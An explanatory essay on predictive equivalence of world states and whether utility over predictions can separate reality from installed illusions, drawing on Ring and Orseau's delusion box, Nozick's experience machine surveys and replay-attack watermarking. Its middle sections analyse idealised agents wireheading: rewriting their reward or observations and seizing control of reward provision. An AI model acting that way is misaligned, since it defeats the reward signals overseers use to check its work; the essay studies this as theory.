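# Telling reality from an installed illusion by what an agent would observe under every possible action

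## What does it mean to group world states by what an agent could observe?

Two possible states of a world are predictively equivalent when an agent would have the same chance of making the same observations in both, whatever it chose to do. Computer scientists and physicists have used relations of this kind since the late 1980s to build compact models of systems whose inner workings they cannot see.

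An agent could also use this relation to describe the world states it prefers, by what it would observe after each possible sequence of actions. Such a description might still work if the agent changed its mind about what the world consists of. But a device could feed the agent pleasing observations while the world is bad. The actions available to the agent and the quality of the illusion determine whether the description can distinguish that world from one that is as good as it looks.

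### Actions, observations and tests

At each step, the agent picks an action from a fixed set, and the world returns an observation from another fixed set. The *latent state* is the condition the world is in, whether or not the agent can observe it. For each action, the latent state determines how likely each observation is and how likely each possible next latent state is. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

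A *history* is the record of what the agent has done and seen so far. A *test* is a finite sequence of future actions with the observations that might follow. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, treat a test as an experiment that someone could run on the system, and define its *prediction* as the probability of those observations given those actions. For actions a₁ … aₖ and observations o₁ … oₖ, after a history h, the prediction is

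P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ).

The actions are given, to the right of the bar, so a prediction doesn't include a forecast of what the agent will do. An agent that never intends to open a certain door still has a prediction about whether it would see daylight if it opened the door.

A prediction can also start from a latent state instead of a history. Two latent states s and t are *predictively equivalent* when

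P(o₁ … oₖ | s, a₁ … aₖ) = P(o₁ … oₖ | t, a₁ … aₖ)

for every finite sequence of actions and every sequence of observations of the same length. A *predictive class* is a set of states that are all predictively equivalent to one another. It helps to picture a table that Singh and colleagues use in one of their proofs, with a row for each latent state, a column for each test and a prediction in each cell. Equivalent states are the ones with identical rows.

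*Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Rafols, Ring and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a robot in a cross-shaped building with one central square and four arms of four squares each. The robot can turn left, turn right or advance, and its only sensor reports whether there is a wall directly in front of it. The 17 squares and four headings make 68 latent states. A robot facing the end wall of the north arm has the same predictions for every test, however long, as one facing the end wall of the east arm, because the arms are copies of each other. The 68 states therefore fall into at most 17 classes, with 16 for the combinations of square and heading within an arm and one for the centre, where all four headings look alike.

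Although the definition covers infinitely many tests, it can be checked for a known model with finitely many states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives an algorithm that takes a model with n latent states and finds at most n tests, none longer than n steps, from which the predictions of all other tests follow by fixed weighted sums. Two states that give the same predictions for these tests therefore give the same predictions for every test.

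An agent usually doesn't know the latent state. Its belief assigns each state a probability given its history, and it predicts a test's outcome by averaging the predictions for each state, weighted by these probabilities. If two states are equivalent now, nothing the agent does can change its odds between them, because every future observation is as likely under one as under the other. The agent may still think one state is more probable, but only because of what it already believed.

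### How this differs from passive prediction

Ordinary forecasting predicts what will happen if the agent acts as expected. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, formally distinguish this from predicting what would happen under any possible actions. A model of the environment captures how observations depend on whatever actions are taken, while a model of what they call the realised joint process captures only the actions and observations that this agent will actually produce in this world.

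Even in a toy system, grouping states by passive prediction can give a very different result from grouping them by tests that include every action. Littman and colleagues describe a row of five positions with two actions. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the right end produces a 1. An agent that expects only to float forecasts an endless run of zeros from every position, so passive prediction groups all five together. Tests that include a reset separate them. An immediate reset gives a 1 only from the right end, a float followed by a reset identifies the neighbouring position, and longer tests distinguish all five.

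The same system shows that predictions can change while the observations stay the same. If the agent starts at the right end, the chance that a reset would give a 1 is initially 1. It drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and continues to fall towards 0.2, while the agent sees only zeros. A comfortable illusion is similar, because nothing looks wrong while the agent acts as planned, and any evidence against the illusion lies in actions the agent doesn't plan to take. A relation that counted only the actions an agent takes would merge more states than predictive equivalence does.

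### Where the idea comes from

Tests in roughly this sense come from Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994, first version 1987). They imagined a robot trying to work out the structure of an unknown environment. A test was a sequence of actions followed by a single sensation, and the environments were deterministic, so each test either succeeded or failed in a given state. The robot had a perfect model once it knew the result of every test in its current state. They required the robot to experiment because earlier results had shown that learning such a system from passively collected data is computationally intractable in general. With experiments, their procedure inferred an environment based on Rubik's Cube in about two minutes on a computer of the time, after visiting a tiny fraction of its states. The equivalence classes that the paper counts are groups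 of tests whose results match in every state, not groups of states.

Littman and colleagues extended the idea to systems that involve chance. Their predictive state representation drops latent states and describes the present situation by a list of predictions for a few well-chosen tests, called core tests. They remark that someone who knew the outcome of every possible test would know everything there is to know about the system. Singh and colleagues wrote down the infinite table of predictions for all tests after all histories and defined the system as that table, treating POMDPs and other representations as models of it. This is a sensible convention for an engineer who wants to predict and control, but it is a substantial claim for someone who cares about what lies behind the observations, and most of the disagreement about illusions depends on whether one accepts that claim.

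Physicists reached much the same construction from a different starting point. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, study systems that turn input streams into output streams. They group two pasts together when both lead to the same probabilities for future outputs given every future input, and they call these groups causal states. If the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations, this is predictive equivalence applied to histories instead of latent states. Baltieri and colleagues describe causal states as what a predictive state representation would be if it used all tests instead of just a core set.

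Bisimulation is a related notion that is easy to confuse with predictive equivalence. In the form used in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), two histories are bisimilar when, under every action, they bring the same rewards and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar histories. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) proves, in its setting, that histories in the same causal state are also bisimilar. Unlike bisimulation, predictive equivalence is defined only by actions and observations, so a reward matters to it only if the agent can observe it, and it does not determine which classes are desirable.

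### The smallest set of states that still predicts everything

Replacing each latent state with its class loses no predictive power, because the class determines the predictions for every test, both now and after further actions and observations. After the agent takes action a and sees o, the new prediction for a test is the old probability of seeing o and then the test's observations, divided by the old probability of seeing o. Both probabilities are predictions for tests, so the class already determines them.

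If a modeller groups states more coarsely by merging two from different classes, those states differ on at least one test, and any single prediction for that test is wrong for one of them. Barnett and Crutchfield prove the matching result for histories. Causal states predict the future as well as the complete record of the past does. Any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states, so the causal states need the least memory. Leaving aside exceptions of probability zero, they are the only grouping that predicts this well with so little memory.

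"Smallest" here refers to the number of groups, and a description can be far shorter than a list of groups. *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation* (Rudary and Singh, 2003) describes a ring of k bits that an agent can rotate in either direction. The agent sees only the leftmost bit, which it can also flip. Any two of the 2ᵏ settings differ on some test, so there are 2ᵏ classes, but the predictions of k + 1 tests are enough to identify the ring's class. A ring of 20 bits has about a million classes and needs only 21 tests.

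Models with quite different contents can have the same classes. For example, one model of a lamp with a button has two latent states, *on* and *off*, and pressing the button switches between them. Another model has a hidden dial with four positions, *north*, *east*, *south* and *west*. Each press turns the dial one position clockwise, and the lamp shines when the dial points north or south. For every sequence of pressing and waiting, *north* and *south* give the same observations as *on*, and *east* and *west* give the same observations as *off*. The four dial positions therefore form two classes, which match the two states of the simpler model. A utility function over these classes cannot express a preference between *north* and *south*.

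In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use the word "interface" for the full set of probabilities that link an agent's action sequences to its observations. They show that different world models can generate the same interface. One such model always exists, a trivial one whose state is the entire history so far.

### Why attach value to the classes

The definition doesn't rank the classes. The argument for ranking them comes from agents that change their minds about what the world contains, more than from the example of a dial that has no effect on the lamp.

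De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its model of the world. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists ontological crises as an open problem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a more everyday example. An agent can't use a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy unless it can identify John Smith and his health among the variables of the model it has learned.

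De Blanc's own proposal is to map the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that each new state can take over the utility of the old states it corresponds to. He ignores the states' names and looks for a map that lets each model stand in for the other. If you translate a state into the other model, take an action there, and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same result and sensor readings as in the original model. He measures how close the match is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The agent's actions and sensor signals, the only things the two models share, stay fixed throughout.

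De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched right end to right end and left end to left end, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two inner squares of the old corridor. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

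If the agent had stated its goal as a prediction, it would have needed no map. The test "step left and see neither end, then step right and see the right end" has probability 1 at the right end and 0 on every other square, in both the old corridor and the new one. This is why putting value on predictions is attractive. But in the old corridor, "step left three times and see the left end only on the third step" also has probability 1 only at the right end, and in the new corridor it has probability 1 only on the square next to the right end. De Blanc mentions that square as a possible, though strained, answer, because the corridor turned out to be longer than expected. The goal can therefore be stated as a prediction in both models, but someone still has to decide which prediction the goal was about.

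Predictions can describe more than positions in a corridor. *Relational Knowledge with Predictive State Representations* (Wingate, Soni and colleagues, 2007) uses a simulated table of blocks and an eye that the agent can move. The paper defines "block a is on block b" by a test in which the agent finds a and sees a, then looks down and sees b. Block a is on block b exactly when this test has probability 1. Similar definitions could cover many ordinary goals.

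A screen that displayed block b whenever the eye moved down from block a would pass the test with no block b on the table. If value depends on predictions, a good enough illusion may count as the real thing. De Blanc raised a related objection to observation-based utility, meaning a utility function computed from the agent's observations alone. Designers care about changes in the world, but the observed signal is only a proxy for them, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. A utility function over predictive classes is harder to satisfy with an illusion, because it depends on what the agent would observe under every course of action, not only on what it does observe. That may still not be enough to rule out illusions such as the delusion box of artificial intelligence theory and the experience machine of moral philosophy.

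### Three kinds of illusion

A *delusion device* is anything placed between the world and an agent's senses that replaces true observations with chosen ones. Suppose an agent's camera points at a bare garden, but a screen in front of the lens shows flowers. We can compare this with a garden that really is in flower, seen through a camera with nothing in front of it.

If the agent can push the screen aside, the device is removable, and the agent has a *removal test*, a test whose actions include trying to take the device away and then looking. "Push at whatever is in front of the lens, see bare soil" is likely if the screen is there and unlikely if the garden really is in flower. The two states therefore belong to different predictive classes, even if the agent never pushes.

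An *irremovable device* is one that the agent cannot remove or bypass by any available action, such as a screen welded to the camera when the agent has no other camera. Being irremovable does not by itself put the two gardens in the same class. The picture may lag when the camera turns quickly, or the flowers on the screen may fail to move when the agent sprays water at them. Any such flaw gives some test a different probability from the one it has in the real garden. The agent could then detect that something is wrong but still be unable to see the soil.

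An *undetectable simulation* gives every test the same probability as the real world would, including every test in which the agent tries to remove something. By definition, it shares a predictive class with the real world, so any utility function over the classes must assign both the same value. It must also be irremovable, unless the world behind it looks just like the simulation, because a removal test would otherwise reveal it. Rosas and colleagues start from the philosopher's brain in a vat and apply the idea to building simulated worlds for testing AI systems. The designer can leave out whatever doesn't affect the interface, and the agent inside could not distinguish the result from a full simulation, however intelligent it was, because both would supply the same evidence.

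## Why do agents that value their observations choose an illusion?

An agent whose utility depends only on its observations can do well by changing the world or by changing the observations directly. Changing the observations is often easier, and an agent can do it without being confused about what is real. For example, an agent that puts up a screen showing a garden in bloom may know that the real garden behind it is bare.

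Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this choice with an imaginary mechanism called the delusion box. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but its idealized reasoning helps the analysis because if such an agent chooses an illusion, the cause is its utility function and not poor reasoning.

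### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which represents the world, and a box between that world and the agent's senses. Every action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. The part aᵉ acts on the inner environment, which returns an observation oᵉ. The part d is a program that the box runs on oᵉ, so the agent receives d(oᵉ). In the garden example, aᵉ might be "water the beds" and d might be "replace every camera image with flowers". The box starts with a program that leaves every observation unchanged.

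The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as each argument requires. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs, and some of the arguments are only a few sentences long.

They compare four agents, which differ only in what they count as utility and in how they weight the future.

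### The reward-seeker and its threshold

The reward-seeking agent reads one part of each observation as a reward between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise the total over a fixed number of future steps. If there is a box, the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 at every step.

How sure must it be that the box exists? Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, even if the agent gets nothing at all in the case where there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent gets a perfect reward in the case where there is no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

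P > P × r + (1 − P),

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once P passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 may hold out longer, but will use it once P passes 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The threshold rises with the expected reward r, but for any r below 1 the agent will use the box if it is confident enough.

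The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will switch. The agent may switch much earlier, because the derivation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If sending a program to a nonexistent box has no effect, for example, the agent loses nothing by trying, so any probability above zero that the box exists is enough for it to switch.

The reward-seeker can rewrite only the reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it still receives accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use and note that the agent, unlike the human, keeps its ability to reason.

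They clarify what the agent does with that information by letting the environment alter its code. In a simplified case, the code can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that sets every output of the box to 0. The reward-seeker gets full reward for as long as its code survives, and they argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. So the agent remains active under the illusion and still uses information about the real world, because threats to its code come from there.

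In this model the reward is the agent's utility, but designers usually intend a reward as a message, where a high number means that something in the world is satisfactory. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that must work out from its observations what the reward stands for. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute this. It would then have an incentive to take control of the reward, a move often called wireheading.

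### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes m steps, and reaching the goal honestly takes n steps. Using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻ᵐ and the honest route is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. If m is 3 and n is 10, this threshold is 1/128, which is below 1%. If the honest route is as quick as the fabricated one, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to cheat.

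The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors in an environment q with prior probability ρ(q), so it makes few errors in a simple environment and many in a complicated one. A box that prints endless zeros is about as simple as an environment can be. Once the agent gives more than half its remaining probability to environments with a box, it programs the box to print something predictable.

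Unlike the reward-seeker, these two agents generally have to overwrite their observations of the world to achieve their goals. This becomes a disadvantage if the environment can damage their code. The prediction-seeker has to observe the world to stay safe, but those observations are likely to cause prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), evaluated at a fixed distance in the future, where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its history h. Using the box could help it establish that the box exists. After that, observations it writes itself give it no information about the inner environment, and while it receives them it misses observations that could. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, which does not rule out occasional use. Their argument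 is for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The knowledge-seeker has no more direct access to the world than the other three agents, because its utility depends only on its record of actions and observations. It differs from them because it can succeed only with observations it could not have supplied itself. For each of the others, some sequence of observations counts as success whatever its source, and the agent can write that sequence.

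Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may therefore be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That depends on the agent wanting knowledge and little else. It would prefer a real garden to a picture of one, but it would value bare soil as much as flowers if it could learn as much from the soil.

### The agent can always switch the box off

The agent chooses d afresh at every step, so it can always choose the program that leaves its observation unchanged. Even after looking at false flowers for a thousand steps, it needs only one more step to see the soil. The delusion box is therefore removable, and leaving the observation unchanged and seeing bare soil is a removal test.

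Three of the four agents use the box anyway. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker gain nothing from the removal test, and the reward-seeker may already be looking at the soil, with a false reward of 1 beside it. Their utility depends on the observations they receive, not on what they would see with the box switched off. A utility function over predictive classes would count the probability of seeing soil even if the agent never looked. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard instead computes utility from the agent's model of the environment.

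### Nozick's experience machine

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar choice, faced by people, since the 1970s. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, and once in the tank you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

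He argues against the view that nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. The best-known version is hedonism about well-being, on which only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. Hedonism is a rough human counterpart of observation-based utility. A pleasure is not an observation, but on both views, nothing matters unless it affects what the subject experiences or observes.

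In the 1974 version, the client comes out of the tank every two years to choose the next two years of experiences. That makes the machine a removable device as well, at least if the client is free to refuse to go back in. Even a client who never suspects anything can detect the machine by carrying on with life for two years and seeing whether they come out of a tank, which would almost certainly not happen to someone who had never plugged in. In 1989, Nozick asked instead about entering for the rest of one's life with no memory of having done so, and he mentioned no scheduled breaks.

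Nozick expects readers to refuse, and he infers from this that something matters to them besides experience. He suggests that people want to actually write the novel or make the friend, not just have a convincing experience of it. They may also care about what they are like, and he thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Many may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

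He then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" would turn you into the sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine" would produce whatever results you would have produced in the world. He finds these disturbing too, because they live our lives for us, and he suggests that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that this contact is valuable whether or not we desire it. He also set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences might themselves be a real world, as some philosophers now think a perfect simulation would be.

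### Are people just attached to the life they have?

For decades philosophers treated Nozick's argument as close to decisive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one incomplete count found 28 scholars who said it refuted hedonism or the wider family of views that value only mental states. Nozick hadn't surveyed anyone, but he was right that most people would reject the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

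People often refused the machine for reasons other than the ones Nozick had in mind. Of those who refused, 34% rejected something the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing, so the breaks that let people leave the machine also put some of them off.

A more general reply is that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are *status quo bias*. If this bias explains the refusals, people who believe they are already in the machine should be reluctant to leave it.

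Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). The McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of his vignette, in which the people who run the machine apologise for connecting you by mistake. They let you choose whether to go back to your real life or stay connected, and if you stay, they will erase your memory of the conversation.

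De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 American undergraduates. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 3 of the 24 chose to leave the machine and go back to it. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half went back. When they were given no details about real life, 54% went back. When De Brigard added to this last version that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% stayed in the machine.

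The Monaco result is the hardest to reconcile with Nozick's view. Leaving the machine would have given the students contact with reality and presumably plenty of pleasure, yet half chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they know. He still defends this reading in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he names risk aversion as another possible influence and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

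But it isn't clear that this attachment is a bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that someone who leaves the machine loses particular people and places, and that it is rational to hold on to things one values. He also criticised De Brigard for using small samples and giving too little detail about how the study was run. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, points out that losing one's relationships and home would explain De Brigard's results just as well as status quo bias does.

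An online survey gives this some support. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that they had already tried and found vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Of these, 42% said that accepting would be best for themselves. Another 101 people considered the same offer, but were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and that they would have no contact with them whatever they chose. In this group, 68% said that they should accept. Many people, then, wanted to stay in reality largely because of their family and friends, though about a third still chose reality without them.

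### Boris and the stranger's choice

De Brigard's reversal moves the status quo into the machine, so any status quo bias now favours staying there. In his 2014 study, Weijers tried to avoid bias in either direction by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked participants to judge which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else and assuming that the machines always work perfectly.

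About 55% of the 77 students who read this version said that Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in under Nozick's wording. Weijers's comparison suggests that status quo bias doesn't explain the whole difference. He tested the stranger's choice with and without the half-and-half life that was meant to neutralise the status quo, and found no significant difference (p = 0.457). In an earlier run with slightly different wording, 60% of 124 students chose the machine with the status quo neutralised and 48% of 93 without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Most of the shift from 16% to 55% must therefore come from the other changes, such as choosing for someone else and reading a different description of the machine.

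Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's options differ in pleasure as well as in reality. Someone could think that reality matters and still send Boris into the machine because it is much more enjoyable. Rowland reads De Brigard's figures the same way. Far more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco, as we would expect if people valued both pleasure and reality but gave pleasure more weight.

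So Rowland rewrote the story to make Boris equally happy either way, and showed it to 81 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk. This time 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because it didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland had anticipated this objection and checked the written explanations. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. We would also expect indifferent participants to split roughly evenly between the boxes.

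Another difficulty, which is harder to answer, is that people give up no pleasure by choosing reality when both options are equally pleasant. Even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters therefore has reason to choose reality, in case it matters too. The 90% figure suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

In a 2018 study, Igor Douven and Frank Hindriks varied the means of delivery instead. Given a short version of Nozick's thought experiment, 29% of participants accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that gave similar pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the pill is a different thought experiment, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. A reward-seeker that rewrites only its reward resembles someone who takes the pill, while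 the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to change what they perceive, as someone who enters the machine does.

In a study published in 2019, Guido Löhr found that philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine and were only slightly more consistent than other people, even though philosophers have practice in accepting odd stipulations. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the scenario or added something to it, such as one respondent's reason that his girlfriend would be sad.

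### What the answers say about what people value

The surveys are fairly good evidence that most people don't value experience alone. They are much weaker evidence of how much people value reality, because the share who choose the machine ranges from under 10% to 87% depending on who is choosing, how pleasant each life is and what happens to their friends. The fact that most people value reality also doesn't imply that it is valuable, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't imply that everyone ought to. One can argue that the best explanation of why people care about reality is that it is valuable, but this argument gets weaker with each rival explanation that fits the survey answers equally well.

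The answers also don't settle which kind of utility function would match people's preferences. Refusing Nozick's 1974 machine is a reason to reject a utility function over experiences alone. But it is not a reason to choose a utility function over latent states rather than one over predictive classes, because the scheduled breaks already put life in the tank in a different class from life outside.

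Nozick's other example, from 1989, has the same limitation. He says we would not wish our children a happy life built on "deceptions they would never detect", in which their friends sneer at them in private and their spouses are unfaithful. The children never detect the deception, but they could do so by coming home early, for example, or reading a letter meant for someone else.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin have proposed a stricter comparison between two lives with exactly the same experiences, one in reality and one in a machine. Hedonists must rate these lives as equally good, but most people seem to prefer the real one. The lives can still differ in what the person would have experienced by acting differently. Someone who cares only about predictive classes can therefore prefer the real life too, unless the machine would also have matched reality under every course of action the person never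 took. The Boris vignettes also leave this open, because they specify that he will believe he is in reality and that the machine works perfectly, but not what he would find if he looked for the tank.

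## Can an action that removes the device tell the real world from the illusion?

An action that removes the device can tell the real world from the illusion if it has some chance of success and the world behind the device looks different from the picture. An example with made-up numbers shows why even a tiny chance is enough, and how little it may help in practice.

### A diamond and a screen

A room either contains a diamond or is empty, and the agent's only sensor may have a screen in front of it, which gives four latent states. Without the screen, the sensor reads "diamond" if the diamond is there and "no diamond" if it isn't. With the screen, it always reads "diamond".

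The agent has two actions. "Look" only reads the sensor. "Remove" takes the screen off with probability p, if there is one, and then reads the sensor. Neither action affects the diamond, and a screen that comes off stays off. The chance of reading "diamond" after a single action is then:

| Latent state | Look | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, sensor open | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond absent, sensor open | 0 | 0 |
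| Diamond present, sensor screened | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond absent, sensor screened | 1 | 1 − p |

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) calls a table of this form an "outcome matrix" when its columns are a core set of tests.

If the agent can only look, three of the four rows contain a 1. Longer tests don't separate those three states, because looking changes nothing and the sensor would read "diamond" every time. The real diamond therefore shares a predictive class with the empty room behind a screen, which is the confusion the agent needs to avoid.

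If the agent can also try to remove the screen, and the attempt succeeds with probability p, it will then see no diamond with probability 0 if the diamond is really there and probability p if the screen is hiding an empty room. Any p above 0 therefore distinguishes the two states. If p is 0, the screen can't be removed, so trying to remove it has the same result as looking, and the two states are again indistinguishable.

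The agent still needs to look before it removes anything. If removal always works, "remove" gives "no diamond" in both empty rooms, the one with a screen and the one without, so the agent can tell them apart only by looking first.

The two states with a diamond stay merged whatever p is, because a screen that shows a diamond in front of a real diamond doesn't change any reading, before or after it comes off. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the diamond to be there. Someone who shares Nozick's wish for contact with reality might object to the screen, but a utility function over predictive classes could not express that objection.

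### How many attempts it takes

To find out which row of the table it is in, the agent has to try. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the illusion survives n attempts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.05 after 300. For small p, it takes about 3/p attempts to bring this chance down to 5%. A screen that comes off one time in a million would therefore need about three million attempts, but it is still in a different class from the real diamond, as is a screen that comes off half the time.

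*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay about agents that care about things they don't directly perceive, uses a standard similar to predictive equivalence. It defines states by the consequences of the agent's interaction with the environment, so two states differ only if the agent could tell them apart statistically. Neither standard depends on how long it would take to tell them apart.

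One "no diamond" reading proves that the room is empty, but "diamond" readings only make the illusion less likely, however many there are. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between a real diamond in the open and an empty room behind a screen with p = 0.01. After 100 attempts that all read "diamond", it should still give the illusion a probability of 27%, and after 300, about 5%. If it had started out 99% sure of the illusion, it should still be 83% sure after 300 such attempts.

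These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that one screen in a hundred has a catch that opens at the first try, and the rest are welded on. The first attempt still has a 1% chance of success, but an agent that fails once will fail every time, so 99% of the illusions survive however many attempts it makes. Repetition helps only if a screen that stayed on could still come off at a later attempt. "Catch" and "welded" are now separate latent states, and the empty room behind a welded screen is in the same class as the real diamond.

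### When the picture is too steady

Now suppose the diamond is unguarded and has a 5% chance of vanishing in each time step, just before the sensor is read. If the diamond was there to begin with and the sensor is open, ten readings in a row will all be "diamond" with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With the screen in front of the sensor, all ten will be "diamond" with probability 1.

Looking alone now separates the open room from the screened one. An agent that has seen only "diamond" for 100 steps should suspect a screen, because such a run is about 170 times as likely with the screen as without it. But even once it knows it is looking at a screen, it has to remove the screen to find out whether the diamond is still there, because both screened rooms always show "diamond". If p is above 0, the four latent states are now in four different classes, so the two with a diamond are no longer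 merged.

A better screen could imitate the losses by switching to "no diamond" with a 5% chance per step and staying there. Looking would then not reveal the screen. But the screen would also show the diamond missing as often as the unguarded room does, which defeats the usual purpose of a pleasing illusion.

The agent can also fail to suspect the simple, steady screen if it thinks the diamond may be guarded. A guarded diamond that never vanishes also produces the reading "diamond" at every look, so any test made up only of looks has the same predicted results in that state as in the screened states. A device built to please the agent would most naturally imitate this better world, and the agent would again have to try removing the device to tell the two apart.

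### Exposing an illusion without removing it

Engineers who protect industrial plants deal with real devices of this kind. In 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet took control of centrifuges at a uranium enrichment facility in Iran and made them spin until they tore apart. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room saw normal readings.

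A replay is hard to spot by watching because the readings are genuine and only their timing is false. The usual alarm compares each reading with the one a model of the plant predicts. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, show that under certain control policies, the chance that this alarm detects a replay falls to the chance of a false alarm, so its output doesn't help reveal the attack. They analyze linear systems, where responses are proportional to inputs. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, find that such a detector can also fail in nonlinear systems when used alone.

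The controller can detect replayed readings by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to its normal commands and keeping the signal secret. In a healthy plant, the readings respond to the watermark. Replayed readings contain responses to old watermarks, so they don't match the new one. Weerakkody and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one party in a cryptographic exchange sends to the other to check that the reply is fresh.

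The watermark exposes the replay because the plant's actual readings depend on what the controller does now, and the recorded ones don't. Nobody has to remove the replay or see the true readings behind it, so the method would work even against a device that can't be removed, just as spraying water could expose the screen welded to the camera. The watermark doesn't show what the centrifuges are doing, but an operator who knows that the readings are false can shut the plant down.

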